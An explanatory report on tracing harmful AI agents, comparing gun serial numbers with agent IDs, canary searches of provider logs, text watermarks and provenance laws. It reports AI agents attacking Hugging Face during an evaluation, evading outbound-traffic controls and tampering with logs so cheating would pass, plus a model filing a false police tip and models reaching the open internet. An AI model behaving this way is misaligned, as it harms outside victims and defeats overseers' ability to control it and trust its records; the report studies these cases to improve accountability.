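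If the ID had survived anyway, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion, about a week before the two companies made the connection. That would probably have been too late to prevent most of the damage at Hugging Face. But agents were still attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, and an earlier call might have allowed OpenAI to stop them.

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If each instance had carried its own ID, Hugging Face might have collected hundreds of them. To reach OpenAI, it would have needed only the part the IDs shared. The parts unique to each instance would have been more useful afterwards, when investigators had to work out which agent did what.

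OpenAI also missed chances to act sooner for reasons unrelated to IDs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in its research environment, and staff linked it to the same type of evaluation that later produced the attack. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

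The companies could also have compared evidence when they first spoke. If Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server name by 17 July and mentioned it, the trace might have ended three days earlier. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name or whether it recognised the name as OpenAI's.

Hadfield and colleagues warn that future attacks could be harder to attribute, for example when a malicious operator covers its tracks. In this incident, the responsible party investigated itself and then contacted the victim. A criminal would do neither, so nine days is a poor guide to how long it would take to trace a criminal's agents.

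### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the site's tip form, saying it might have information about a murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

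The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it marked as spam in the records of the website, which had never forwarded it to them.

The police had the tip, but nothing on it showed that an AI had written it, and they had no reason to search through spam. Anthropic had the log that could connect the tip to a model and a test. But no victim had complained, so nothing outside the company prompted a search, and the tip was likely to be discovered only if Anthropic reviewed its own records.

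It is unclear how many of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and how many passed between then and telling the police. The volume of records may partly explain the delay. In a separate inquiry, Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A search for hacking might miss an ordinary form submission.

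Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But if the site had not marked the tip as spam, detectives might have wasted time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

If Anthropic had identified the model by signing its web requests, and the police site had checked for signatures, the site could have rejected the tip immediately, or the police could have called Anthropic the same day. But the site accepted the tip without a name, as a service for frightened witnesses probably should. It could not refuse every unsigned tip without also turning away human witnesses.

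In both incidents, an AI company ran the agents itself and volunteered what it knew, so neither shows how well investigators could trace a customer's agent when the provider has not noticed anything wrong.

### Planting text for a provider to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a method for tracing an agent that carried no identifier. An investigator plants distinctive content, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that hosts the agent's model then searches its logs for the canary.

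Suppose an agent is running a refund scam by text message, and one of its targets complains to the messaging platform. With the target's permission, the platform's abuse team continues the conversation, mentions a made-up reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, and notes the time. To write a reply, the agent has to send the message to its model, so the code ends up in the model provider's log next to an account.

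The platform doesn't know which provider that is, so it sends the code and a narrow time window to all of them. Each searches only the sessions active in that window. The provider that finds the code can warn the customer or suspend the account. It can also give the customer's details to police who have the necessary legal authority.

Unlike a microstamp, which a gun leaves at the crime scene, a canary is something the investigator gets into the agent's records. Nobody has to mark the agent beforehand, and ordinary users don't have to register or identify themselves.

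The method is harder to use when investigators can't contact the agent. They then have to guess where it will go next and leave a canary there, for example on a web page. A wrong guess produces no match, but it doesn't implicate anyone.

Exact codes can also get lost by accident. Speech-recognition software may transcribe one wrongly, or the agent may leave it out when summarising a long conversation. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use a combination of ordinary features, such as the caller's mood, the topic and the style of speech, because the combination is much rarer than any one feature. The investigator secretly picks a few features from a longer list and works them into the conversation. The provider uses software to estimate which of them appear in each session, and reports the sessions that contain enough of them.

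### Success rates and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on about 200,000 computer-generated conversations, on web pages from a public archive, and on an agent attempting 15 hacking challenges. The search recovered every code they planted in the conversations and the challenges. Agents often strip down a web page before the model reads it, so the web page tests mainly checked whether a code would reach the model. Each visible code the researchers report got through more than 60% of the time, even when another language model did the stripping.

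Combinations of features gave less certain results. The table shows the results when the researchers planted five features and nobody tried to interfere. The last column applies the error rates to a hypothetical search of 10,000 innocent sessions.

| Setting | Features required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | Mistaken matches in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
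| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages, stricter rule | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |

As with the ballistic image databases, even a low error rate produces many wrong candidates in a large search. The narrow time window makes the search much smaller, but a large provider could have far more than 10,000 sessions active at once, and the investigator would have to ask several providers. Each provider would rank its matches, so the right session might be near the top, but a match alone would be weak grounds for suspending an account.

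A second round of planting could remove most of the false matches. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only about 0.02% of innocent conversations would match both times, and the search would still find about 93% of the marked ones. The errors may not be independent, though, because an unusual conversation could match twice for the same reason. The agent would also have to stay in contact long enough for a second round.

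The success rates may be somewhat too high because the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones they were compared with. This gave the software more data to analyze, and the researchers did not correct for it. The mistaken-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions.

Search time for exact codes rose in proportion to the number of documents searched, and matching on tokens, the fragments of text that models process, was about twice as fast as matching letter by letter. A provider with years of logs would have to search only the sessions that were active in the time window. Chocron and colleagues conclude that the method would work at the scale of a large provider, but their speed test went up to only 13,000 documents. Searching for features also takes more computing than searching for exact codes, because the software has to analyse every session.

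### What a search of the logs requires

The method works only when the agent uses a hosted model, because otherwise no provider has a log to search. An investigator would need cooperation from companies that host open-weight models for customers, as well as from the best-known AI companies. An operator who knows about the method can also make a match less likely, though this often makes the agent work less well.

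Even a correct match may lead only to the next business in a chain. If the scam agent runs on a small company's chatbot service, the account with the provider belongs to that company, which must then find the user in its own records. The user may have signed up with a false name or a stolen card.

Investigators may not always have to plant a canary. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long passage the agent read can serve as one if no other session in the time window contains it. They also assume that providers log what their models write. If the police in Philadelphia had suspected that an AI wrote the tip, they could therefore have sent its exact wording and submission time to several AI companies.

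That search would have succeeded only if it had covered Anthropic's internal tests. The agents in both July incidents were part of AI companies' own work, not running on a customer's account, so a search limited to customer logs would have missed them.

Providers also need to keep the logs where their agents can't alter them. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood found that agents tried to tamper with logs to help their cheating pass an evaluation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Investigators may not need those logs for a trace, but an agent with a reason to change one log could have a reason to change another.

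Victims need help from AI companies in other ways too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which a smaller organisation might not have been able to do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns more generally that a single organisation's controls cannot address some failures between agents.

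ATF traces guns only for law enforcement, but Chocron and colleagues would also accept search requests from platforms' abuse teams and infrastructure companies. This would make tracing faster, since a platform can often act before the police have opened a case, but it would also create opportunities for abuse. For example, a shop that wanted to know which competitor's agent was checking its prices could plant a code, then request a search by describing the visits as an attack.

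Chocron and colleagues want providers to verify who is asking, limit the number of requests and keep a record of each one for auditors. They also recommend that providers review a match through their abuse or legal process before acting on it. These rules seem necessary, but if every request took weeks, the method would lose much of its advantage over an ordinary investigation.

### The privacy cost of keeping logs longer

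A search can succeed only if the provider still has the log. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed records that were less than two weeks old, while Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about an event that had happened almost three months earlier. If Anthropic had deleted such logs after 30 days, it might never have connected the tip to its model.

Keeping all records for longer would put a lot of private material at risk, nearly all of it belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. People ask AI systems about their health, debts and marriages, and agents read their users' emails and files. The longer a provider keeps these records, the more of them a thief could steal or a government could demand.

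Running the search inside the provider limits part of this risk, because the investigator sees only the matching sessions. But mistaken matches could still expose innocent customers, since somebody may have to read their conversations to rule them out. Searching this way also doesn't protect stored logs from theft.

As a compromise, providers could keep the full text only briefly but keep the account, the time and a set of hashes for longer. A hash is a short value computed from a passage of text, and nobody can turn it directly back into the passage. A provider could compare the hash of a planted code with the stored hashes even after deleting the readable conversations. Hashes would not work for combinations of features, which require the text itself or other data computed from it. Someone with access to the hashes could also test a guess about what a customer had written.

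Providers could also keep logs for a short time by default, and preserve particular sessions when an investigator asks. That would help in cases like Hugging Face's, where the victim noticed the harm within days, but not when the victim doesn't notice before the logs are deleted.

A law could instead let providers keep logs but restrict how anyone may search them, as Congress did with the records of closed gun dealers. Investigators could search for a specific passage in a narrow time window, but not for everyone who had discussed a certain subject. Gun owners' objection to ATF's archive would also apply here, because a later government could change the rules.

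The two July incidents give little reason to keep full logs for years, since both were discovered within three months. But they are a biased sample, because incidents that take longer to discover may still be unknown.

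## Marks in AI outputs

Nothing in the false tip that Philadelphia police received in July 2026 showed that an AI had written it. European law now requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce, including text. Companies mainly use watermarks, which are part of the content, and signed provenance, which is attached to a file. Either can show that AI was probably involved, and often which company's AI it was, but the marks now in use generally don't name the person who asked for the output.

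### A text watermark and its test

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. Often several candidates would do equally well, and the software picks one at random. A watermark uses these choices to leave a pattern that readers don't notice.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known watermarking scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before generating each word, the software splits the vocabulary into a favoured subset and the rest. A secret key and the last few words determine the split, so it keeps changing and looks random to anyone without the key. The software then makes the favoured words somewhat more likely but still allows the others, because sometimes the only right word is among them.

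Anyone with the key can reconstruct the subsets and count how many of the words came from them, without access to the model. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the standard test, which in slightly different symbols is

z = (g − γT) / √(γT(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words tested, g is the number that came from the favoured subset, and γ is the share expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of favoured words over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, or the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

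Suppose a text has 200 words, half the vocabulary is favoured for each word, and 130 of the words are favoured ones. Chance alone would give about 100, so the surplus is 30. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, which makes z about 4.2. If the formula's assumptions hold, unmarked text would score that high only about once in 90,000 tests.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, compares a marked and an unmarked AI-written continuation of a passage about a turtle. The unmarked text had 51 words the marking method favours out of 91, giving a z-score of 1.15. The marked text had 72 out of 100, giving a z-score of 4.4. The test's threshold was 4, so it classified both correctly.

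Marks are much harder to detect in short texts. If 26 of 40 words are favoured, the share is the same 65% as in the 200-word example, but z is only 1.9, a score that unmarked text would reach about 3% of the time. If the share stays the same, a text has to be four times as long to double its z.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a scheme that Google DeepMind published in 2024. In Puccetti's example, the software draws eight candidates for the next word from the model's usual probabilities, then uses three secret lists in turn to cut them to four, two and finally one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the method changes only the source of the randomness, so over many sentences it doesn't make the model use particular words more often. When Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users, their ratings did not differ significantly from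 those of other users.

### False positives and ordinary editing

At a threshold of 4, the formula predicts a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 30,000, so a platform that tested a million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 32 of them. The formula also assumes that each word is an independent draw, but people repeat phrases, and a repeated phrase can produce the same favoured words each time. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reported a higher false-positive rate in its experiments than the z test predicted. Providers should therefore set their thresholds by testing a large amount of human writing rather than relying on the formula.

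Anthropic's public explanations of its watermark describe where the mark is weak but give no rate of false positives or missed detections. After the words "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the software cannot leave a mark by choosing among words. Code and factual passages therefore carry less of the signal than stories or essays.

Light editing leaves much of the pattern in place. Puccetti reports that Kuditipudi and colleagues, testing a related scheme in 2023, could detect marked passages as short as 35 tokens after random edits replaced up to half the tokens, though success depended heavily on how predictable the text was. Kirchenbauer's team found that paraphrases often keep stretches of the original long enough to carry the mark. But someone trying to remove a text watermark can usually succeed if they accept somewhat worse writing.

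A mark that survives can still mislead people about who wrote something. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy, translate or format their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on the text. This is more of a problem for translation, where Claude chooses every word, than for correcting grammar and punctuation, which leaves nearly all the person's words in place and may change too few to detect. If a student wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it into English, the whole text would be marked. A teacher could correctly conclude that Claude had processed the essay, but not that the student hadn't written it.

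### Forged marks

Forgery is more serious for tracing because it can produce a false lead. Suppose Claude writes a long, watermarked answer about a medicine, telling patients not to take it with alcohol. Somebody deletes the word "not" and posts the result. The watermark survives the loss of one word, so the dangerous advice still appears to come from Claude.

Puccetti finds a trade-off between making marks hard to remove and making them hard to forge. Marks that survive editing remain on text that someone has maliciously altered, whereas marks that nobody can forge, such as digital signatures, are easy to remove. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that attackers can also reverse-engineer some watermarking schemes and put the mark on text the model never wrote. A provider with logs of the original conversation could show that the posted text differed from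 what its model wrote. Without those logs, it would have trouble proving this.

### Why naming an account takes about 30 bits

A yes-or-no watermark needs only one bit of information. Identifying one account among a billion takes about 30 bits, since 30 bits can distinguish 2³⁰, or roughly 1.07 billion, possibilities.

Researchers have designed watermarks that carry longer messages. The software can split the vocabulary into several groups instead of two, with each group standing for a number, and a detector reads the message by counting which groups come up most. But the bits have to share the text's words, so in a 200-word text carrying 30 bits, each bit would get fewer than seven words. If each word points to the right value of its bit 65% of the time, a majority vote among seven words is right about 80% of the time, and all 30 bits would be right in only about one text in 800.

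A provider could instead give every account its own secret key and test a text against all of them. With a billion accounts and a threshold of 4, about 32,000 accounts would match by chance. The ballistic image databases had the same problem. To make even one false match unlikely, the provider would need a threshold of about 6.7. At the same 65% share of favoured words, a text would have to be about 500 words long to reach that threshold.

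A watermark can therefore identify the account behind a long report but not a typical scam message. Images and recordings have more room for a hidden signal because they contain far more data. Providers also have privacy reasons not to identify accounts. Anthropic states that neither its watermark nor the key could reveal a user, organisation or conversation.

A watermark can still lead to an account indirectly. Each provider has its own key, so a match shows both that AI was involved and which provider to ask. Investigators could then ask that provider alone to search its logs for the passage, as Chocron and colleagues propose for planted text. The mark would only need to identify the provider, and the logs would identify the account for as long as the provider kept them.

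### Signed provenance and what happens when it is stripped

Most signed provenance follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use. When an AI system makes an image, the provider's software records this in a short statement, usually with the time. It adds a hash computed from the image, signs both, and stores them with the signature in the file's metadata. Verification fails if somebody changes the statement or moves it to a different image.

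The signature protects the note from alteration but doesn't keep it in the file. If a platform strips the metadata from an uploaded picture, the picture looks the same, and a checking tool can't distinguish the file from one that never had a note. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways metadata can be lost, so many people will remove the note without knowing it was there.

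The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires companies that sign it to put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in images, video, audio and document files. If a platform removes the metadata, the watermark may survive. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one. The watermark requirement clearly applies to free text over 200 tokens, though the code acknowledges that detection may be less reliable at that length than in very long text.

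The two layers don't fully make up for each other's weaknesses. Puccetti points out that someone could remove the signed note from a document and then alter the wording while the watermark stayed in place. A reader would then have only the watermark, which is the easier mark to abuse.

According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, AI companies that sign the code also agree not to intentionally remove existing marks when their systems transform someone else's file, and to forbid their users from intentionally stripping metadata. Those commitments don't bind a social network that hasn't signed. Platforms may also be reluctant to display the marks they receive. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, relays evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

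### Models that people run themselves

The software that runs a language model usually adds the watermark while choosing each word. As Raschka explains, this doesn't require retraining the model. It also leaves the mark out of the model's parameters, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with other software and get output with no watermark.

Puccetti suggests that developers of open-weight models try to build the mark into the parameters during training, an approach called structural marking. But people who have the parameters can retrain the model on a modest amount of new data, and the mark may not survive. Puccetti opposes restricting open-weight models to solve this problem.

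Signatures are no easier to impose on these users. Software that signs files on a home computer would need a private key stored there, and the computer's owner could copy the key and sign anything. The European code therefore waives its key-security requirement for signatories where the deployment doesn't allow a key to be handled safely, and gives local deployment as an example.

### From voluntary marks to required ones

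OpenAI developed a text watermark years ago and dropped it. According to Search Engine Journal, almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey had said they would use the product less if it marked their text. If only one company marks its text, it risks losing those customers to a competitor that doesn't. When Puccetti finished the Commission study in January 2026, none of the major providers offered an easy way to check whether its model had written a given text, though Google came closest.

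A legal duty on every provider removes most of that disadvantage, and marking has since spread quickly. Anthropic now lists 19 models that mark their text, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Some developer settings can leave text from six older models without a reliable mark. One of the six is Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the false tip in Philadelphia. A similar tip today might still be too short to test for a mark, and the police would only check if they suspected AI.

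They would also need access to a detector. Anyone can use Anthropic's tool for checking signed files, but the company offers its text detector only to selected organisations, including regulators, law enforcement, news media and researchers. Limiting access makes it harder for people to test whether they have removed a mark, but it leaves most recipients of a marked text unable to check it. An investigator who doesn't know which company to ask may have to try each one. According to IPTC, signatories of the European code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, either by routing queries between them or by adding a public sign that shows which detector to use.

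### The European duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that the audio, images, video and text their systems generate carry a detectable, machine-readable mark. The methods they use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

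The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while those already on the market had until 2 December. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 7% maximum given in some Chinese reports applies to practices that the act bans outright (凤凰网, 2026, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*).

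The code of practice is voluntary, but it is the easiest way to comply. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged it adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures. Other companies must convince national authorities that their own methods are good enough. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among those that signed the part for providers.

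It is too early to judge enforcement because the grace period has only just ended. Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网. It can inspect companies, order them to fix or withdraw a system, and fine them. The common technical standards for marks and detectors are still unfinished, so the authorities will at first have to judge companies without them.

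The European rule also affects people outside Europe. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking by region. American police may therefore find a watermark in a threatening letter even though no American law required one.

According to Uuk, the Commission's help desk for the act has confirmed that Article 50 covers agents that interact with people or generate content. However, many of an agent's actions produce no output to mark.

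### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026, after lawmakers postponed it from January. It covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure with their name, the name and version of the system, the time, and a unique identifier. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, an amendment that took effect on 30 September, extended the act to systems with fewer than a million users. The disclosure must now be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. Providers must also offer a free tool for reading it.

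If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, or fails to report back, the provider must inform the state's attorney general. But providers have no duty to monitor their licensees, and the developer of an open-weight model will rarely know who has switched off the marks.

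The unique identifier could work much like a serial number if the provider recorded which account each one came from. But under California's act, the reading tool generally can't reveal personal information without that person's consent, and providers can't demand more personal information from users than they strictly need to comply. Someone could therefore use an image generator without giving a name, and the identifier would lead to an account with no name on it.

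China's labelling measures have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and tell viewers what they find. A provider may leave out the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then log who received the content and keep that log for at least six months. Of the three sets of rules, China's comes closest to requiring a record of the user, but only for people who request content without a visible label.

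The marks differ in how far they take an investigator.

| Mark | What it identifies | What could lead to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's text watermark | Claude's likely involvement | A search of Anthropic's logs for the passage |
| Anthropic's signed note on a file | That Claude made or processed the file | Anthropic's logs |
| Signed metadata under the European code | AI generation or manipulation, and who signed the note | The signer's logs, or personal details the user chose to add |
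| California's hidden disclosure | Provider, system and version, time, and a unique identifier | An account record, if the provider kept one for that identifier |
| China's hidden label | Provider and a content number | The provider's records |

### Objections and compelled speech

When Anthropic announced its watermark, critics argued that any influence on a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the European code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. According to Uuk, that is why the drafters discussed the threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, with the major providers. The ratings of Gemini's answers support Bontcheva, but they come from a company that developed the method, and they would not show a loss of quality too small for users to notice.

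A company could argue that a US marking law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The AI company xAI has challenged a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what they used to train their models. A district court refused to block that law, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. California's output-marking law does not appear to have drawn a similar lawsuit.

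If it does, the state will have a reasonable defence. American courts are usually more lenient when a law requires a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, and an AI system's name and the time it made an image seem to qualify. A challenger could answer that the mark goes into a customer's picture or film, which is the customer's expression and not an advertisement for the provider. A ruling on xAI's case would settle only part of this, because that case concerns a notice about training data on a company's website, which doesn't alter what customers create.

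A law requiring each mark to name the user would be much harder to defend. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and people now use AI to write and illustrate similar political material.

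## Where the comparison between guns and AI agents holds and where it fails

Writers who compare AI with guns are usually arguing about whether governments should restrict AI, and they say little about tracing. The gun-rights newsletter essay *OSD 384*, from Open Source Defense, accepts that AI is dangerous but opposes regulating it. It argues that the Second Amendment suits AI better than the First does, because the Second reflects the idea that dangerous technology should be in many hands. The Daily Beast's *Why the Government Should Regulate AI Like We Do Drugs and Guns* calls for regulation in its title, and urges officials to learn more about AI and prepare for more powerful systems.

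A person could hold either view and still want harmful agents to be traceable. American law gives people a right to own guns and also requires manufacturers to put serial numbers on them. But Open Source Defense objects to government control, so it would have reason to oppose a central registry of agents, much as gun owners oppose a central registry of guns.

Agents are easier to trace than guns at some steps and harder at others.

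| Step | Guns | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Makers must number new guns; people who build their own generally need not | Deployers could issue IDs; people who run their own models have no deployer |
| Survival | Anyone can grind off a number, and the gun still fires | An agent still runs without its ID, but services may refuse it |
| Reading | Police need the gun | A service can ask for the ID before the agent acts |
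| Record | Sales forms, often kept for decades | Logs of each use, often kept briefly |
| Name | The first retail buyer, often from years earlier | The account holder or registered principal at the time of the act |

### Unmarked guns and self-run models

People who finish a kit gun at home and people who run an open-weight model at home avoid identification in much the same way. Marking rules work through businesses that neither group needs. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on internet policy, notes that developers who publish a model's weights can no longer control or see what users do with it. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines that could make someone liable for an agent's acts. All five fail when nobody can identify a developer or deployer to hold responsible.

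Self-run models may be a more serious gap than ghost guns. The main concern about ghost guns is that they are hard to trace, not necessarily that they are more dangerous than other guns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge*. The guardrails on open-weight models are much easier to remove, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports. Someone who switches to one can escape the provider's log and also get help that a hosted model would refuse.

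Users of open-weight models give up some performance. In March 2026, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel estimated in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the gap between the best open-weight models and closed ones was about 15%, and thought it might keep closing.

Shutting down a supplier is also likely to limit the supply of models less than the supply of guns. Late in 2024, police in many cities were recovering fewer ghost guns, and Polymer80, once the largest American maker of ghost gun kits, had shut down, according to The Trace (2025). That December, somebody shot the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in Manhattan, allegedly with a 3D-printed gun. A seller has to keep making kits, but people can copy a printing file indefinitely, and open-weight models are more like the files. Buytaert (2026) points out in *Responsibility follows control* that a developer can't withdraw every copy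 of a model once its weights are public.

But large models need expensive hardware, which many people would have to rent. A cloud company that only rents out the computer may not log what the agent reads and writes, but it does have a customer account and a payment record. Investigators who knew the agent's network address could start with those records. California's new rules on gun barrels take a similar approach, since someone who prints a frame usually still has to get a barrel. Neither approach reaches everyone. Smaller models, for example, run on an ordinary laptop.

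### Services that can refuse an agent

The biggest advantage agent IDs have over marks on guns is that others can require them before dealing with an agent. A gun fires whether or not it has a serial number, but an agent needs somebody else to accept its request to open an account, place an order or rent a computer.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that anyone who does business with an agent should have a legal duty to check that it is registered. Employers already face similar penalties if they don't check that a new employee is allowed to work, as do banks if they don't check that a business customer is registered. Revoking an agent's registration could then work as an off-switch, because the agent would quickly lose most of its economic value.

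Hadfield's August 2026 proposal with Hendrycks and Wu makes these checks optional. That would be cheaper, but each service would decide whether to check based on its own losses, when the harm may fall on someone else. For example, a phone company makes money by selling lines to a scammer's agents, even if the people they call lose their savings. A legal duty to check would matter most in such cases.

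An even stronger rule would deny unidentified agents any legal standing. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own. Every action the company takes would have to carry its digital certificate, and the law would not treat an action without one as the company's. This could work well for contracts, because a court can decline to enforce them, but it would not undo a theft or a threatening message.

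A reader commenting on the August proposal at AI Frontiers objects that registries assume agents will present their credentials willingly. The reader would tie identity to computer chips and have the hardware block forbidden payments and requests. That would be harder to avoid, but it would require new chips in many computers, including those of people who don't want them. Without such chips, refusing an agent helps prevent harms that need a service's cooperation, such as fraudulent purchases, but does little to prevent break-ins.

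### Records of sales and records of use

Gun makers don't know when anyone fires their guns, but the provider of a hosted model can log every call, so its records can show who was using the model at the time of the harm. Guns have often changed hands by the time police recover them, so someone who was logged in to an account when it sent a scam message is much more likely to be involved than a gun's original buyer, though an attacker may have hijacked the account. This advantage disappears once the provider deletes the log, whereas a gun dealer's form may still be useful after 20 years.

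Providers' logs also contain far more private information than gun sales forms do. One way to protect it would be to restrict searches of the logs, as Congress did with the records of closed gun dealers.

AI may be weakening that kind of protection. In *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete*, an unpublished paper by a student, Schlangen (2026) argues that the dispute over ATF's scanned records overlooks what AI can now infer. A ban on searching by name offers less protection if software can work out the name from other data. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that an agent identifier that reveals nothing by itself could still be linked to a user through the times and details in an incident report. Restrictions on searching therefore need to come with limits on what providers keep.

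### Straw purchasers and lent IDs

The first retail buyer of a gun and the registered principal of an agent are in similar positions, because each is the last person whose identity somebody verified. Each may be the offender, a helper or a victim.

A straw purchaser has to show identification to a dealer, sign a federal form and pass a background check, while people might be able to lend an agent ID without leaving home. But the registry can cancel the ID afterwards, whereas a straw purchaser has no further control of the gun after handing it over.

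In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell compares an agent's licence to a Visa card. A person would prove their identity once and then be responsible for whatever their agent bought. An airline would have to check that the agent had a valid licence before selling it a ticket. If someone hacked the agent, the licensing body would shut it down and handle the fraud, as a card company does. Most people don't lend their bank card to a stranger, because they would get the bill. People who were liable for their agents would have the same reason to be careful.

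Vital City's *When Products Can Kill* makes a similar argument for guns, predicting that licensing, liability and mandatory insurance would be highly effective against straw purchases. The prediction is reasonable, but liability is a weak deterrent for a straw buyer who has no money. Insurance would help compensate victims but might do little to discourage the buyer. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* lists available funds and an identifiable responsible party among the conditions the law needs to deal with AI agents in financial or risky work.

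### Cheap copies and short lives

A lent ID can also do more damage than a straw purchase. The trafficker who bought about 23 Glocks in Mississippi needed five transactions. A borrower could run thousands of copies of an agent under a single ID, unless the registry limited the number of agents per principal.

But cancelling the ID would stop all the copies at every service that checks it, whereas police can't disable 23 pistols already on the street.

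Guns last so long that a law requiring marks on new ones, such as a microstamping law for pistols, takes decades to cover most of those in use. Hosted models change much faster. A provider could add IDs to all of its agents in a single update, and customers still on older versions would have to switch to marked ones when the provider retired the old ones. A mandate could therefore cover most hosted agents within months.

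Nobody can retire the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. These models do fall behind newer ones, whereas a pistol from 1995 shoots about as well as it ever did. But an old model that could write a convincing scam message can still write one, so falling behind may not make it harmless.

Agents are also harder to investigate because they can be short-lived. A gun found in a river after ten years may still have its serial number, but an agent may run for only a few seconds, and by the time someone complains, the provider may have deleted the only record that it ran.

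### Agents that avoid identification themselves

A gun keeps its serial number unless somebody removes it or it wears away, but an agent might avoid showing its ID without being told to. Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility that AIs with no human principal could try to run themselves on poorly monitored computers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got around controls on their outgoing traffic. They apparently did so to succeed in an evaluation, not to hide who owned them, but the same behaviour could defeat an ID system.

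This makes a missing mark harder to interpret. A ground-off serial number suggests that somebody had something to hide, but an agent might drop its ID on its own without its principal knowing. Lawmakers could hold principals responsible for missing IDs whatever the cause, but that rule only works when investigators can find the principal by other means.

An agent could also have a reason to keep its ID. Arbel and colleagues argue that AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal. If an A-corp held those resources and could spend them only with its certificate, an agent that abandoned the certificate would lose the resources it needs to continue. Serial numbers have no similar protection, because a gun works equally well without one.

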